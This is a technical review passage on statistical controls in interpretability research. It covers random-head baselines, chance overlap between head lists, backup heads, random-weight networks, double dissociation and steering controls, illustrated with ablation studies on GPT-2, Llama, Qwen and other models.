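### Effects measured in standard deviations

Researchers often express an effect as the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the average random set:

z = (effect of identified set − mean of random sets) / standard deviation of random sets

If the random sets have almost no effect, their standard deviation is close to zero, so even a small effect can have a very large z. Suppose removing the identified heads lowers accuracy by two percentage points, while removing random sets lowers it by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The effect is 20 standard deviations. In another model, removing the identified heads lowers accuracy by 30 points, and the random sets average zero with a standard deviation of five points. That effect is only six standard deviations, although the drop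 in accuracy is 15 times as large.

Using more prompts can also inflate z. When random sets have no real effect, any spread between their scores is measurement noise. Quadrupling the number of prompts roughly halves this noise and doubles z, even if the identified heads have the same effect. In the limit, the random sets all score the same and z is undefined.

Huang's experiment with five copying heads in GPT-2 small shows how a stricter control can increase z. Matching the random sets by layer reduced the gap between their average effect and that of the five heads from 0.383 to 0.361 nats. But the layer-matched sets' effects also varied less, partly because these sets excluded the five heads. If both sets of scores were normally distributed, their reported ranges would imply standard deviations of about 0.044 without layer matching and 0.029 with it, so z would rise from roughly 9 to 12.

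A large z can therefore mean that the identified heads have a large effect or that the random heads have very little effect. To tell which, a reader needs the identified heads' effect and the range of the random sets' effects, both in the original units, such as percentage points or nats.

### Chance overlap between lists of heads

Researchers also use random sets to judge whether two lists of heads agree. If one list contains a heads and another contains b, both drawn at random from N heads, each head on the first list has a b/N chance of being on the second. The expected number of shared heads is

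expected overlap = ab/N

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, applied this to a transformer with 1,024 heads, which they had trained to choose steps in simple logical proofs. For each of nine tasks, they took the ten heads with the most connections in the extracted circuits. They also measured every head's effect by intervening on it, and counted how many of the ten were among the 100 heads with the largest effects. Choosing heads at random would give about 0.98 matches per task on average, or 8.79 among the 90 selections across all tasks. The observed totals ranged from 31 to 46 across two versions of the model and two kinds of intervention.

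This agreement, at 3.5 to 5.2 times the chance level, may be weaker than it looks. The expected figure of 8.79 assumes that the selected heads could come from any layer, but they were concentrated in particular layers. If all the selections came from one layer of 128 heads, and that layer contained 50 of the 100 most influential heads for each task, picking heads from it at random would give 90 × 50/128 matches, or about 35. The method would then have found the right layer but not which of its heads matter.

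A fairer reference keeps the number of selected heads in each layer and draws the heads at random within it. The expected number of matches for a task is then the sum, over layers, of

(selected heads in the layer) × (influential heads in the layer) / (heads in the layer)

The right comparison depends on the claim. If a researcher only wants a short list of heads worth testing, finding the right layer is a success, and it should count as one, as it does when the random heads are drawn uniformly from the whole model. A claim that the method identifies individual heads requires a comparison with random heads from the same layers.

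The rule for breaking ties can also create overlap. Sheng and Fu compared the top ten heads in a standard version of the model with the top ten in a version with 75% of its weights fixed at zero, and the lists shared about eight heads. Two lists of ten chosen at random from 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 on average (10²/1,024). But many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties by taking heads in numerical order, so two lists of tied heads would match if both began at the lowest number. When the researchers broke ties at random, the lists shared only about 0.5 heads on average. A random baseline should use the same selection procedure as the real lists, including the rule for breaking ties.

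In the same study, changing the reference also changed the significance of a result. The researchers grouped connections by layer and type, then compared the ten highest-scoring groups in the two versions of the model. The Jaccard index, the number of shared groups divided by the number of distinct groups across both lists, was 0.163. Random lists averaged 0.126 when every group had an equal chance of being drawn (p = 0.040). When high-scoring groups were more likely to be drawn, the average rose to 0.155 and p to 0.319.

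The second reference is not automatically better, because Sheng and Fu weighted the groups by each model's own scores. If the two versions really use the same connections, those connections will score highly in both, and the random lists will overlap more as a result. The weighting then removes some of the agreement the researchers are looking for, much as matching control heads on their effects removes the difference between them and the identified heads. The p-value of 0.319 is evidence that the top-ten lists agree no more than the scores would predict, but it is weaker evidence that the two versions share nothing.

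Chance overlap can also be very high when there are few candidates. Two random selections of ten groups from the same 11 share at least nine. When Sheng and Fu extracted circuits twice from the same 75%-sparse model, the Jaccard index was around 0.8, but random selections of the same size scored 0.75 to 0.77.

### Sets that fill much of the model

The same formula gives the expected overlap between an identified set and its own control. If the identified set has k heads and the control is k heads drawn at random from the whole model, a and b are both k, so the expected overlap is k²/N. For Huang's five heads out of 144, this is 0.17 heads, which is negligible. Overlap becomes a problem as k grows, because the expected shared proportion of the set is k/N. A set with 40% of the model's heads will share about 40% of its own heads with each random set.

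If all layers have the same number of heads, matching by layer never lowers the expected overlap between the random set and the identified set. Without matching, the expected overlap is k²/N, where k is the number of heads in the identified set and N is the number in the model. With matching, it is the sum of kᵢ²/n over the layers, where kᵢ is the number of identified heads in layer i and n is the number of heads per layer. The two are equal when the identified heads are spread evenly over the layers, and otherwise the matched overlap is larger.

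If a model has N heads and k of them are identified, a random control of k heads can avoid overlap only if k is at most N/2, because it must come from the other N − k heads. Layer matching applies the same limit to each layer. If a layer has n heads and more than half of them are identified, the control must include at least 2kᵢ − n of that layer's kᵢ identified heads.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, ran into this limit with sets of heads chosen from the model's weights alone. The study measures how well the output of one component lines up with what a later component reads:

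C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

W is the matrix the earlier component uses to write to the residual stream, R is the matrix the later component uses to read from it, and the double bars denote the overall size of a matrix. C lies between 0 and 1. Wang linked pairs of heads with unusually high values of C and used a standard clustering algorithm to divide the heads into communities. In GPT-2 small, one community of 30 heads contained all five known induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it.

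To test whether this community carries out copying, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. The intact model's loss was 12.40 nats per token lower on the repeat than on the first block. Mean-ablating all 30 heads in the community removed 94.7% of this difference. For five layer-matched random sets, the median reduction was 1.9% and the maximum was 4.9%. Ablating only the five induction heads removed 60.8%.

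Wang then repeated the test in five other models, with a new set of random draws for GPT-2 small. Layer-matched controls came from outside the community where possible, and size-matched ones always did. The control columns give medians over five random sets:

| Model | Community heads / all heads | Copying lost: five induction heads | Copying lost: community | Copying lost: layer-matched control | Copying lost: size-matched control |
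|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 / 144 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 / 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 / 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 32 / 144 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 / 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 / 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

A loss above 100% means that the repeat became harder to predict than the first block.

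In Pythia-2.8B, the community took up more than half of the heads in 17 layers, so no separate layer-matched control was possible. Wang's control shared 222 of its 443 heads with the community. It destroyed 90.5% of copying, almost as much as the community did, but because of this overlap, the result is not evidence that other heads matter as much.

The size-matched control removed 443 of the 581 heads outside the community and destroyed only 2.9% of copying, so the model can lose most of those heads and still copy almost perfectly. But the five random sets are weak evidence about variation, because any two of them share about 76% of their heads. The random sets also lie mostly in different layers from the community. And even if the community contains all the heads that matter for copying, this result only narrows the search to 43% of the model's heads.

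Smaller sets would make a better test. A researcher could draw 50 heads at random from the community and 50 from outside it, with equal numbers in each layer, and repeat this many times. Sets of this size could be matched without overlap, except in layers that the community fills almost completely. The repeated draws would also show whether the importance is spread across the community or concentrated in a few heads.

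The layer can matter a great deal even in a much smaller set. In Pythia-160m, layer-matched controls destroyed 27.4% of copying, while controls matched only on size destroyed 6.9%. A researcher who matched only on size would have credited the community with damage that comes from removing random heads in those layers. Removing the community still did far more damage than either control.

In GPT-Neo, ablating the community destroyed 101.3% of copying, but ablating random sets of heads destroyed 97.1% when they were matched by layer and 63.5% when matched by size. The layer-matched sets shared two of their 32 heads with the community, which may have contributed, but the size-matched sets shared none. Deleting two random directions from the model's residual stream also removed 60% to 98% of copying, so the model seems fragile to almost any disturbance. Wang treats the GPT-Neo result as a caveat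 instead of as evidence for the community, though without the random sets it would have looked like one of the best results in the table.

In GPT-2 large, copying may instead have failed because the whole model was badly damaged. Removing its community raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, which divides the typical probability of the right token by about 120. Neither control can rule out general damage as the cause, because both did much less damage to copying and Wang does not report how they affected the loss on ordinary text. The damage-matched control described earlier would be a better comparison.

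### Backup heads

When a head is removed, backup heads can take over its role and hide its real effect, which researchers call self-repair or the "Hydra effect". A comparison with random heads cannot detect a head that has a backup, because removing it looks as harmless as removing a head that does nothing.

Wang broke up the GPT-2 small community to see how its parts combine. One of its members, head 11 in layer 4, attends to the previous token and is well placed to supply the induction heads with what they need. Each part had its own five layer-matched controls:

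| Heads removed | Number | Copying lost | Controls, median | Controls, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Other community heads | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 36.1% |
| Both of the above | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% |

The 24 other heads would fail a test against random sets, because at least one of the five controls did more damage. Removing the previous-token head did more damage than removing its controls, but eliminated only 1.9% of copying. Removing that head and the 24 others together eliminated 72.9%, far more than the 15.4% sum of their separate effects. A researcher who tested these two parts only separately would probably dismiss both.

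Redundancy is the natural explanation. The previous-token head and some of the 24 can apparently substitute for each other. Removing the previous-token head caused a drop of 59.4 percentage points when the 24 had already been removed, compared with 1.9 in the intact model.

To test a head that may have backups, a researcher can remove the suspected backups in both conditions. Here, one condition would remove the 24 heads and the previous-token head, and the other would remove the same 24 and a random head from layer 4. If removing the random head does little damage beyond that of removing the 24 alone, the previous-token head's effect is specific to that head. Wang's controls for the set of 25 do not test this, because they replace all 25 heads.

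Self-repair also affects the random sets. Ablating a small random set that includes an important head may do no damage, because a backup head takes over. A larger set is more likely to include both the head and its backup. Damage can therefore stay near zero as random sets grow and then rise steeply, so the damage from random sets of one size is a poor predictor of the damage from sets of another size.

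Keeping a set of heads and removing everything else avoids the problem, because no backups remain. If either of two heads can do a job, removing one doesn't affect performance, but keeping only that one shows that it is enough. Sufficiency tests for circuits work this way. Their weakness is that several different sets may each be enough, as the 75 copying circuits suggest.

### Networks with random weights

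A network with random weights, the other kind of random control introduced earlier, tests something different. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this control. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis without correction for multiple tests found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

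The paper reports a similar demonstration on a randomly initialised BERT, using 300 sentences from film reviews. A simple classifier trained on the network's activations could predict to some extent whether a review was positive, although the network had learned nothing about language. The classifier could do this because random layers still pass on some information about which words they received. A researcher who looked only at a trained BERT might have taken the same accuracy as evidence that the model had learned about sentiment in training.

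To test against random weights, the researcher repeats the whole analysis, including the search for important components, on many randomised networks. The results form the reference distribution, and the trained network's result has to stand out from it. When the paper applied such a test to classifiers of this kind, some apparent discoveries disappeared and the remaining effects became much smaller.

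Besides randomising every weight, a researcher can reinitialise a single block to test whether a finding depends on what that block learned, or use a partly trained model to test when the relevant structure appeared. Wang used full randomisation and also made a comparison over training. In an untrained network with GPT-2's shape, about 4% of head pairs were aligned much more or much less than chance would predict. In the trained GPT-2 small, the share was 89% for one of the three kinds of connection between heads. In Pythia-160m, unusually strong alignment appeared within the first thousand training steps, while most of the unusually weak alignment developed later.

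These results show that training created the pattern of connections, which the random heads could not have shown. They cannot show that the 30 heads in GPT-2 small matter for copying. The evidence for that comes from the ablations and the random heads.

A test against random weights can detect a discovery method that finds convincing patterns in any network, or a classifier that gets its information from the input instead of from anything the model has learned. It cannot detect general damage from ablation. Random heads in the trained model serve that purpose, but they can miss a flawed discovery method. For example, a method that picks the most active heads might beat random sets on almost any task, whether or not its explanation of those heads was right.

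Neither comparison solves the problem that several sets can work equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and describes correcting for random-weight artefacts as "a low bar". The 75 copying circuits would probably pass that test, since a network with random weights cannot copy, but they would still be 75 different circuits. Repeating the search with new prompts, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did, shows how much of a circuit is stable. In their study, 57% to 82% of the connections common to all five conditions appeared in every search, depending on the model, compared with only 1% to 2% of those found in a single condition.

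## Does beating random sets show what the components do?

Beating random sets shows that a group of components matters more to a behaviour than most groups of its size. It doesn't show whether the group is specific to that behaviour or whether its label correctly describes what it does. Researchers can test specificity by measuring the effect on other tasks, but testing the label requires experiments that do more than remove components.

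### How general damage passes for a specific effect

Researchers usually measure refusal, flattery or lying by counting how often the model does it. A model that can only write gibberish does none of these, so any ablation that damages the model that badly will seem to have removed all three.

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* found a few "universal heads" whose removal harms many tasks at once. Llama-3.1-8B has three, all in its first two layers. Removing only head 29 in layer 1 lowered accuracy by 81 percentage points on mathematics, 63 on writing code and 38 on general benchmarks. The model then answered every question in one set of coding problems with the same function, which tests whether a number is prime.

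Like super weights, universal heads rarely turn up in random sets. Five heads drawn at random from 1,024 include at least one of the three universal heads about 1.5% of the time. If a researcher's five "refusal heads" included head 29, removing them would probably end refusals, with a p-value of around 0.015. Because harmless random sets leave the model able to write, they can't show what happens to refusals when it loses that ability.

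AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) had this problem in *The LLM Language Network* when they studied units that respond to language. They showed ten models 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, and selected the coordinates of each layer's output that responded more strongly to the sentences. Removing the top 0.125% of these units lowered scores on three language benchmarks by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for removing the same number of random units. Llama-3.1-8B continued "The quick brown fox" with "of An O of An O of" when 1% of the language units were removed, but still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when 1% of random units were removed.

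The selected units clearly matter, but comparing them to the brain's language areas implies that they are also specific to language. People with damage confined to those areas can lose much of their language and still do arithmetic and reason about other people. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that their ablated models cannot, because a model that no longer understands its input fails every task put to it in words. Comparison with random units cannot show whether the selected units are specific to language or are needed for the model to work at all.

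Matching the random units more closely by location does not necessarily help show what the selected components do. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) identified a few "keystone" neurons whose removal makes a language model collapse. Removing equal numbers of random neurons from each type of weight matrix did only limited damage.

### A second task with room to fall

The simplest remedy is to also measure a task that should not depend on the claimed function. The model must already do that task well enough for its score to fall, and GPT-2 small did not do well enough on Huang's arithmetic questions. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization* used four general benchmarks. Removing the five heads it had identified for mathematics lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 40.6 points on school mathematics problems but by only 1.0 point on the benchmarks, so a general collapse does not explain the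 drop in mathematics.

Whether a head looks specific to one task depends heavily on the second task used for comparison. When the researchers removed universal head 29, the average score for swearing and rhyming rose by 0.3 points. If they had compared mathematics only with swearing and rhyming, head 29 would have looked almost perfectly specific to mathematics.

The same damage to a model can also lower scores more on some tasks than on others. A long calculation can go wrong at any step, while a yes-or-no question needs only one right word. Mild damage throughout a model might therefore lower the score by 30 points on the calculations and 5 on the questions, even though nothing specific to mathematics is missing. To allow for this, a researcher can measure the gap between the two drops for the identified set and rank it among the gaps for random sets, as in Huang's specificity test. But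 this works only if the random sets do some damage. If they are harmless on both tasks, their gaps are all close to zero, and a 25-point gap caused by general damage will exceed all of them.

Another approach is to use a measure that the intervention should improve but general damage would worsen. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, used science questions that a model answers correctly on its own but gets wrong once the user states a wrong opinion. When they removed a few early attention heads, the model agreed with the user less often, its accuracy under this pressure rose, and its accuracy without pressure hardly changed. An incoherent model would also stop agreeing with the user, but it would not start giving the right answers.

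Chen and colleagues ranked the heads for removal by how well each one produced this pattern on its own, so the selection favoured a clean result. A small set of heads was enough in Llama-3.1-8B, but the opinion signal was spread over more heads in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

Researchers should at least count invalid responses separately. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) did this while varying the strength of a steering edit. More than 88% of responses were valid at strengths up to 2.0, but fewer than 68% were valid at 4.0, so a change in the agreement rate at 4.0 could come partly from invalid responses.

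### Matching on general damage

If random sets do little damage, the damage-matched control described earlier uses larger random sets that do as much damage as the chosen components. Suppose that removing the invented model's ten "refusal heads" cuts refusals from 90% to 30% and raises the loss on encyclopaedia text by 0.5 nats, and that it takes 70 random heads to raise the loss as much. General damage is enough to explain the original result if removing 70 random heads also cuts refusals to about 30%, but not if refusals stay at 80%.

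The researcher can also keep the sets at ten heads, draw thousands of them, and use only those that do as much general damage as the identified set. The few extreme random sets in *Calibrated concept profiles* complicate measuring effects in standard deviations, but they are the right controls for this comparison.

A third option is to weaken the identified intervention until it disturbs the model no more than the random one. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) did this with groups of sparse autoencoder features. It measured the disturbance by KL divergence, which is zero when the model's output probabilities are unchanged and grows as they shift. At equal divergence, the selected group moved the target score by 0.730 on average, compared with 0.098 for a random group, and had the larger effect on 24 of 25 inputs. This is good evidence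 that more of the selected group's effect falls on the target. However, the comparison used only one random group, the divergences could not be matched on nine other inputs, and the interventions were so weak that neither group changed the model's answer.

A random edit of the same length as the identified one is a poor control. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that a random direction is nearly at right angles to the directions a model uses, so at equal length it disrupts the model's later computation less. The study instead adjusts the length of the random edit until it changes the output probabilities by the same amount as the identified edit. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), which steers the language a model writes in, also matches some controls on the change in entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Without this match, an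 edit might seem to favour one language when it has only made the model more or less certain.

Two models with equal loss on neutral text can still be damaged in different ways. One may be slightly worse at every word while the other is much worse at a few, so it is safer to match them on more than one measure, such as text loss and the share of valid answers.

### Double dissociation

Scientists who study brain injuries face a similar problem. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) describes Broca's aphasia as a condition in which speech is effortful and ungrammatical but comprehension is preserved. If this were the only pattern, speech might just be easier to disrupt than comprehension. But in Wernicke's aphasia, speech is fluent but makes no sense. Together, the two patterns are evidence that grammar and meaning depend on different parts of the brain.

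This is a double dissociation, in which damage to each set harms only its own task, or in practice usually harms it much more than the other. The design has two advantages over random sets. Both sets are known to do harm, so neither is an inert control, and each comparison stays within one task, so it doesn't matter if one task is more fragile than the other. Set A has to do more harm than set B on task A and less harm than set B on task B, and general damage from a single cause cannot produce both results.

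Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, extended the design to 46 tasks in four domains, using six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each task, they estimated how much every neuron contributed to the difference between the two answers and selected the top 0.1%. They then replaced those neurons' activations with the activations from the paired problem and measured how much accuracy fell on each of the other 45 tasks.

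| Domain of the selected neurons | Loss on other tasks in the same domain (points) | Loss on tasks in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The models with no neurons removed averaged between 81% and 85% in every domain, so all the scores had room to fall. The kinds of error also differed. Removing language neurons caused grammatical mistakes but left the reasoning largely intact, while removing physical-reasoning neurons led to wrong conclusions in grammatical sentences.

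These language neurons behaved very differently from AlKhamissi and colleagues' language units, whose removal produced gibberish. The selection methods probably explain much of the difference. A neuron that the model needs equally for both problems in a pair has about the same activation in each, so Han and colleagues' method gives it a score near zero. AlKhamissi and colleagues' comparison of sentences with non-words doesn't exclude such neurons, and can pick out anything active on ordinary text.

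Tasks in the same domain share vocabulary, which could make their neurons overlap even if the model did no reasoning. To test this, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which represents word meanings but cannot do the reasoning tasks. They found the division between language and everything else, but not the divisions between the three kinds of reasoning. So vocabulary alone probably does not produce the finer divisions, but the experiment does not show what a physical-reasoning neuron computes.

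Other selection methods have failed this test. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, looked for separate units for mathematics and for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe. They selected mathematics units by comparing hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, and theory-of-mind units by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. On all three theory-of-mind tests, removing the mathematics units lowered performance more than removing the theory-of-mind units, the reverse of what a double dissociation requires. On a mathematics benchmark, removing the units that were least active during arithmetic lowered performance more than removing either the most active units or random ones. Strong activity during a task was therefore a poor indicator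 of which units performance depended on.

### Necessary, readable and restorable, but not transferable

Even a clean dissociation does not show what information a set of heads carries. Heads that matter only for adding clock times might represent the instruction to add, keep track of the numbers, or help the model write a time in the right format. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, ran a series of tests on heads to see whether the usual kinds of evidence lead to the same conclusion.

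The study used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and five families of computation: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits (such as odd or even), dates and clock times. A sixth family, factual recall, served as a control. For each family Quirke zeroed every head in turn and scored it by its selectivity:

selectivity = damage to the target family − largest damage to any other family

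Damage is the fall in the log-probability of the right answer. Subtracting the largest damage to any other family is stricter than subtracting the average, because a head that harms just one other family loses its advantage. Quirke then removed the top five heads together.

In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and family, the five heads were cleanly selective. Two sets also did broader damage, and three failed. In Mistral, the five "arithmetic" heads lowered the log-probability of right answers by 0.951 for arithmetic and 0.953 for another family. In a separate check of some combinations, every selected set had an unusually large effect compared with random sets. Comparing the heads only with random sets would therefore have given much less reason for caution.

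The result also depended on how success was measured. Qwen's five arithmetic heads passed the screen easily, with damage of 0.364 for arithmetic and at most 0.051 elsewhere. But when Quirke let the model write its answers to a larger set of questions, removing the same heads turned 10% of correct arithmetic answers into wrong ones, and up to 17.5% of correct answers in another family.

Quirke next tested whether the heads contain readable information about the task. A simple classifier assigned each activation to the family with the nearest average, and was right 76% to 93% of the time. Random heads from the same layers separated the families at least as well as the selected heads. So the model depended more on the selected heads than on random ones, but the selected heads' activations were no better for identifying the family.

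In the third test, Quirke zeroed a head, then restored its original activation at either the prompt positions or the answer positions. For Qwen's leading head for clock times, restoring the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage, and restoring the answer positions repaired 6%. Most of this head's effect therefore occurs while the model processes the prompt, as one would expect if the head represented the requested operation.

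The last test copied the head's activation from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. If the head carries an instruction to add, this should push the model towards the addition answer. The copied activation raised that answer's log-probability by 1.209, but it raised the corresponding score by 1.338 in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation. The head seems to have carried over the general context of the source prompt, and without the control the result would have looked like a successful transfer of addition.

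The same thing happened, or nothing did, with the other heads that matter while the model reads the prompt:

| Model and family | Head | Damage repaired at prompt positions | Rise in source answer's log-probability after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | layer 0, head 0 | 82% | 1.209 (control 1.338) |
| Llama, digits | layer 0, head 5 | 100% | 0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | layer 8, head 11 | 95% | −0.210 |
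| Mistral, dates | layer 25, head 12 | 102% | 0.001 |
| Mistral, comparison | layer 8, head 1 | 95% | 0.126 (controls moved comparably) |

Quirke ran the full transfer test on about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation, and none showed a clean transfer.

To check whether the method could detect a transferable instruction at all, Quirke added a vector already known to represent a task to Qwen's residual stream. Success rose from 26.7% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but stayed at 0% when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. In a small transformer trained to add and subtract, a similar edit could override the prompt, succeeding 94% of the time against 33% for the best random edit of equal size. But this worked in only one of three training runs, because the other two had not formed a compact representation of the operation. The heads may therefore carry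 part of an instruction that these edits could not use. Quirke concludes only that necessity, readability, repair and transfer are separate kinds of evidence, and that passing tests of the first three does not establish the fourth.

### Random masks as a measuring instrument

Quirke also used random sets of heads to estimate the importance of individual heads instead of as a control. The method comes from *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization*. The researcher removes many random sets, records the model's score each time, and fits

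y = β₀ + Φx + ε

Here y lists the scores and β₀ is the score of the intact model. Each row of Φ is a mask, in this case with a 1 for every head removed. The vector x holds the unknown effect of each head, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The fitting procedure can use far fewer masks than heads because it assumes that most entries of x are zero. It also assumes that the effect of removing several heads is the sum of their individual effects.

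In Llama-3.1-8B, 100 masks were enough to find five heads whose removal lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 48.4 points. Testing all 1,024 heads by removing them one at a time found a set whose removal lowered accuracy by 47.9 points. The masks were less reliable at identifying particular heads. On average, 100 masks found half of the top two heads from the one-at-a-time search, and 300 masks found two-thirds.

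Quirke first used 256 masks of 32 heads and allowed 20 heads per family to have an effect. A second run used 1,024 masks of eight heads to "reduce broad-ablation confounds". In a model with 1,024 heads, each head appears in about eight masks in either run, but alongside 31 other heads per mask in the first run and seven in the second.

The other heads in a mask matter because removing any of a few universal heads can wreck the model. If there are three such heads, about 9% of the larger, 32-head masks contain at least one, compared with about 2% of the smaller masks. Once the model is producing gibberish, also removing a mathematics head makes little difference, so the effects are no longer additive and the estimate for that head becomes less accurate. Backup heads and other interactions are also more likely to distort the sum when 32 heads are removed. The smaller masks reduce these problems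 but require four times as many runs.

The masks recovered Qwen's main arithmetic head and Llama's top head for digits, but they didn't recover every set of five heads. A researcher could also use the masks as a random-head control for an identified set of the same size. Quirke's masks of 8 and 32 heads can't serve directly as controls for sets of five, because they remove more heads.

### When a selective effect is enough

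Many practical uses don't require a correct account of what the heads do. A company that wants a model to stop swearing needs an edit that achieves this without changing the model's other behavior. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing five heads lowered the swearing score by 80 points and general benchmark scores by 0.5. The company doesn't need to know whether those heads represent rudeness, informal style or a list of words, as long as the effect is reliable. It was not reliable in Qwen2.5-14B, where the swearing score fell by an average of 32.6 points, with a standard deviation of 30.2 over three runs of the search.

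This defence is sound for the behaviours and side effects that the company has tested, but important side effects can go unnoticed, as with sycophancy. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) tested whether models resist unsupported pressure from a user and whether they still change their answer when the user offers real evidence. Methods that improved one often harmed the other, and the two behaviours relied on overlapping neurons and heads. Shapira and colleagues' sycophancy mask had a similar side effect. Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this side effect because they contain no corrections for the model to accept.

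The defence also fails when the company relies on the label to predict behaviour in new situations. The heads that Chen and colleagues removed carry the user's stated opinion. They had similar effects when the user described the preferred answer without naming it, and when the opinion came in a second message. But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the model's original answer. A company that removed the first set as "sycophancy heads" could still have a model that abandons correct answers whenever it is asked that question.

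## Do steering effects survive random-head controls?

Whether a steering effect survives a random-head control depends on the type and strength of the edit. Edits that copy, reverse or amplify a head's own output have usually worked much better on identified heads than on random ones. But when researchers force heads to attend to a chosen part of an image, random heads sometimes steer the model just as well.

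### Why steering needs its own controls

Ablating a head can remove only what the head contributes, so ablating a random head usually has little effect on a narrow task. Steering adds a signal that the head may never have carried. The residual stream is a sum, so later layers respond to a vector regardless of which head wrote it. A researcher could therefore make a model refuse by adding the right vector to the output of a head that normally has no role in refusal.

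Attention edits have the same problem. If a head that normally attends to text is forced to attend to a picture of a dog, it will copy some information about the picture into the residual stream. The model may then talk about dogs, even though the head normally plays no part in selecting what the model describes. Optimising the edit for a random head can make this effect stronger.

### What to hold equal

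A random-head control for ablation has to match the number of heads and often their layers. A control for steering should also match at least four other properties.

Stöhr and colleagues steered random heads with the same coefficient (α = 2.75) and the same number of heads (1, 7 or 12, depending on the model) as they had used for their identified heads. Steering the random heads did not reproduce the accuracy gains, and in most cases any gain was smaller than the standard deviation between runs.

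Steering two heads with the same coefficient α can produce edits of different sizes. In Stöhr and colleagues' rule, the length of the added vector is α times the distance of the head's output from its average along the direction v. If that distance is typically 2 for an identified head and 0.2 for a random one, then at α = 2.75 the edits typically have lengths of 5.5 and 0.55. The output projection can then stretch one head's edit more than another's, so the fairest place to compare lengths is in the residual stream.

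*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared steering vectors for whole layers with three kinds of control. One had the same length as the real vector, another came from the same examples with shuffled labels, and the third disrupted the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. Across 109 combinations of settings, the real vectors moved behaviour in the intended direction by 0.124 on average, while all three controls averaged close to zero.

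Comparing a steering vector only with a random vector of equal length can make its effect look specific to that vector when it isn't. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), a vector meant to make a Qwen model perform a particular task had an effect of 0.544, compared with 0.175 for a random vector of equal length. But three other structured vectors of that length had effects of 0.612 to 0.665.

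Heads can matter at some token positions and not at others. When Kadir and Sonntag blocked 100 heads from attending to an image, the whole effect came from the positions of the question and answer options. Blocking the heads only at the last position had no effect. A random-head control is therefore unfair if it edits heads at fewer or less important positions than the main experiment does.

A researcher can fit a new steering direction for each random head or reuse the direction from an identified head. Reusing it makes a poor control because each head has its own block of the output projection, so the same 128 numbers produce a different vector in the residual stream in another head. The reused direction is then little better than a random one, and the control does not test what the random head could do with a suitable direction. Stöhr and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting each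 random head's average and direction on the same training data.

*COMPASS* (2026) steers heads towards correct reasoning and controls separately for the choice of heads and the choice of direction. Its main condition steers eight selected heads along their "correctness direction". One control steers eight random heads from the same layers along their own correctness directions, and the other steers the selected heads along a random vector of equal magnitude. Steering random heads along random vectors would complete the design and show how much any edit of that size changes the score.

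### Steering and masking the same heads

Kadir and Sonntag ran the most thorough test of random-head controls for steering. They studied Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 1,152 heads, and tested each identified set of heads for steerability and necessity.

They ranked heads by how much attention each one sent to the part of an image that a question was about. They varied the images (strips of comic panels or of photographs), the question (about a position, such as the third panel, or about an object, as in "Find the truck"), and the tokens whose attention was counted (the last token of the prompt, the words of the question, or the answer). This gave 12 rankings, and the top 100 heads in each formed an identified set. When only the images changed, a median of 84 of the 100 heads stayed in the set, compared with 55 when only the question changed and 49 when only the tokens changed. Rankings from two random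 halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 of their top 100 heads.

For steering, they showed the model a grid of four photographs and a multiple-choice question, with one option for each photograph. Before each steered head turned its attention scores into weights, they changed its score z for every image token:

z → z + β inside the chosen photograph

z → z − β in the rest of the image

They used β = 10,000, which in practice makes a head attend only to the chosen photograph. They steered each set S once towards the photograph for the correct option c and once towards the photograph for a wrong option d. The steering score is the average difference in the probability of c:

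steering score(S) = mean[P(c | S → c) − P(c | S → d)]

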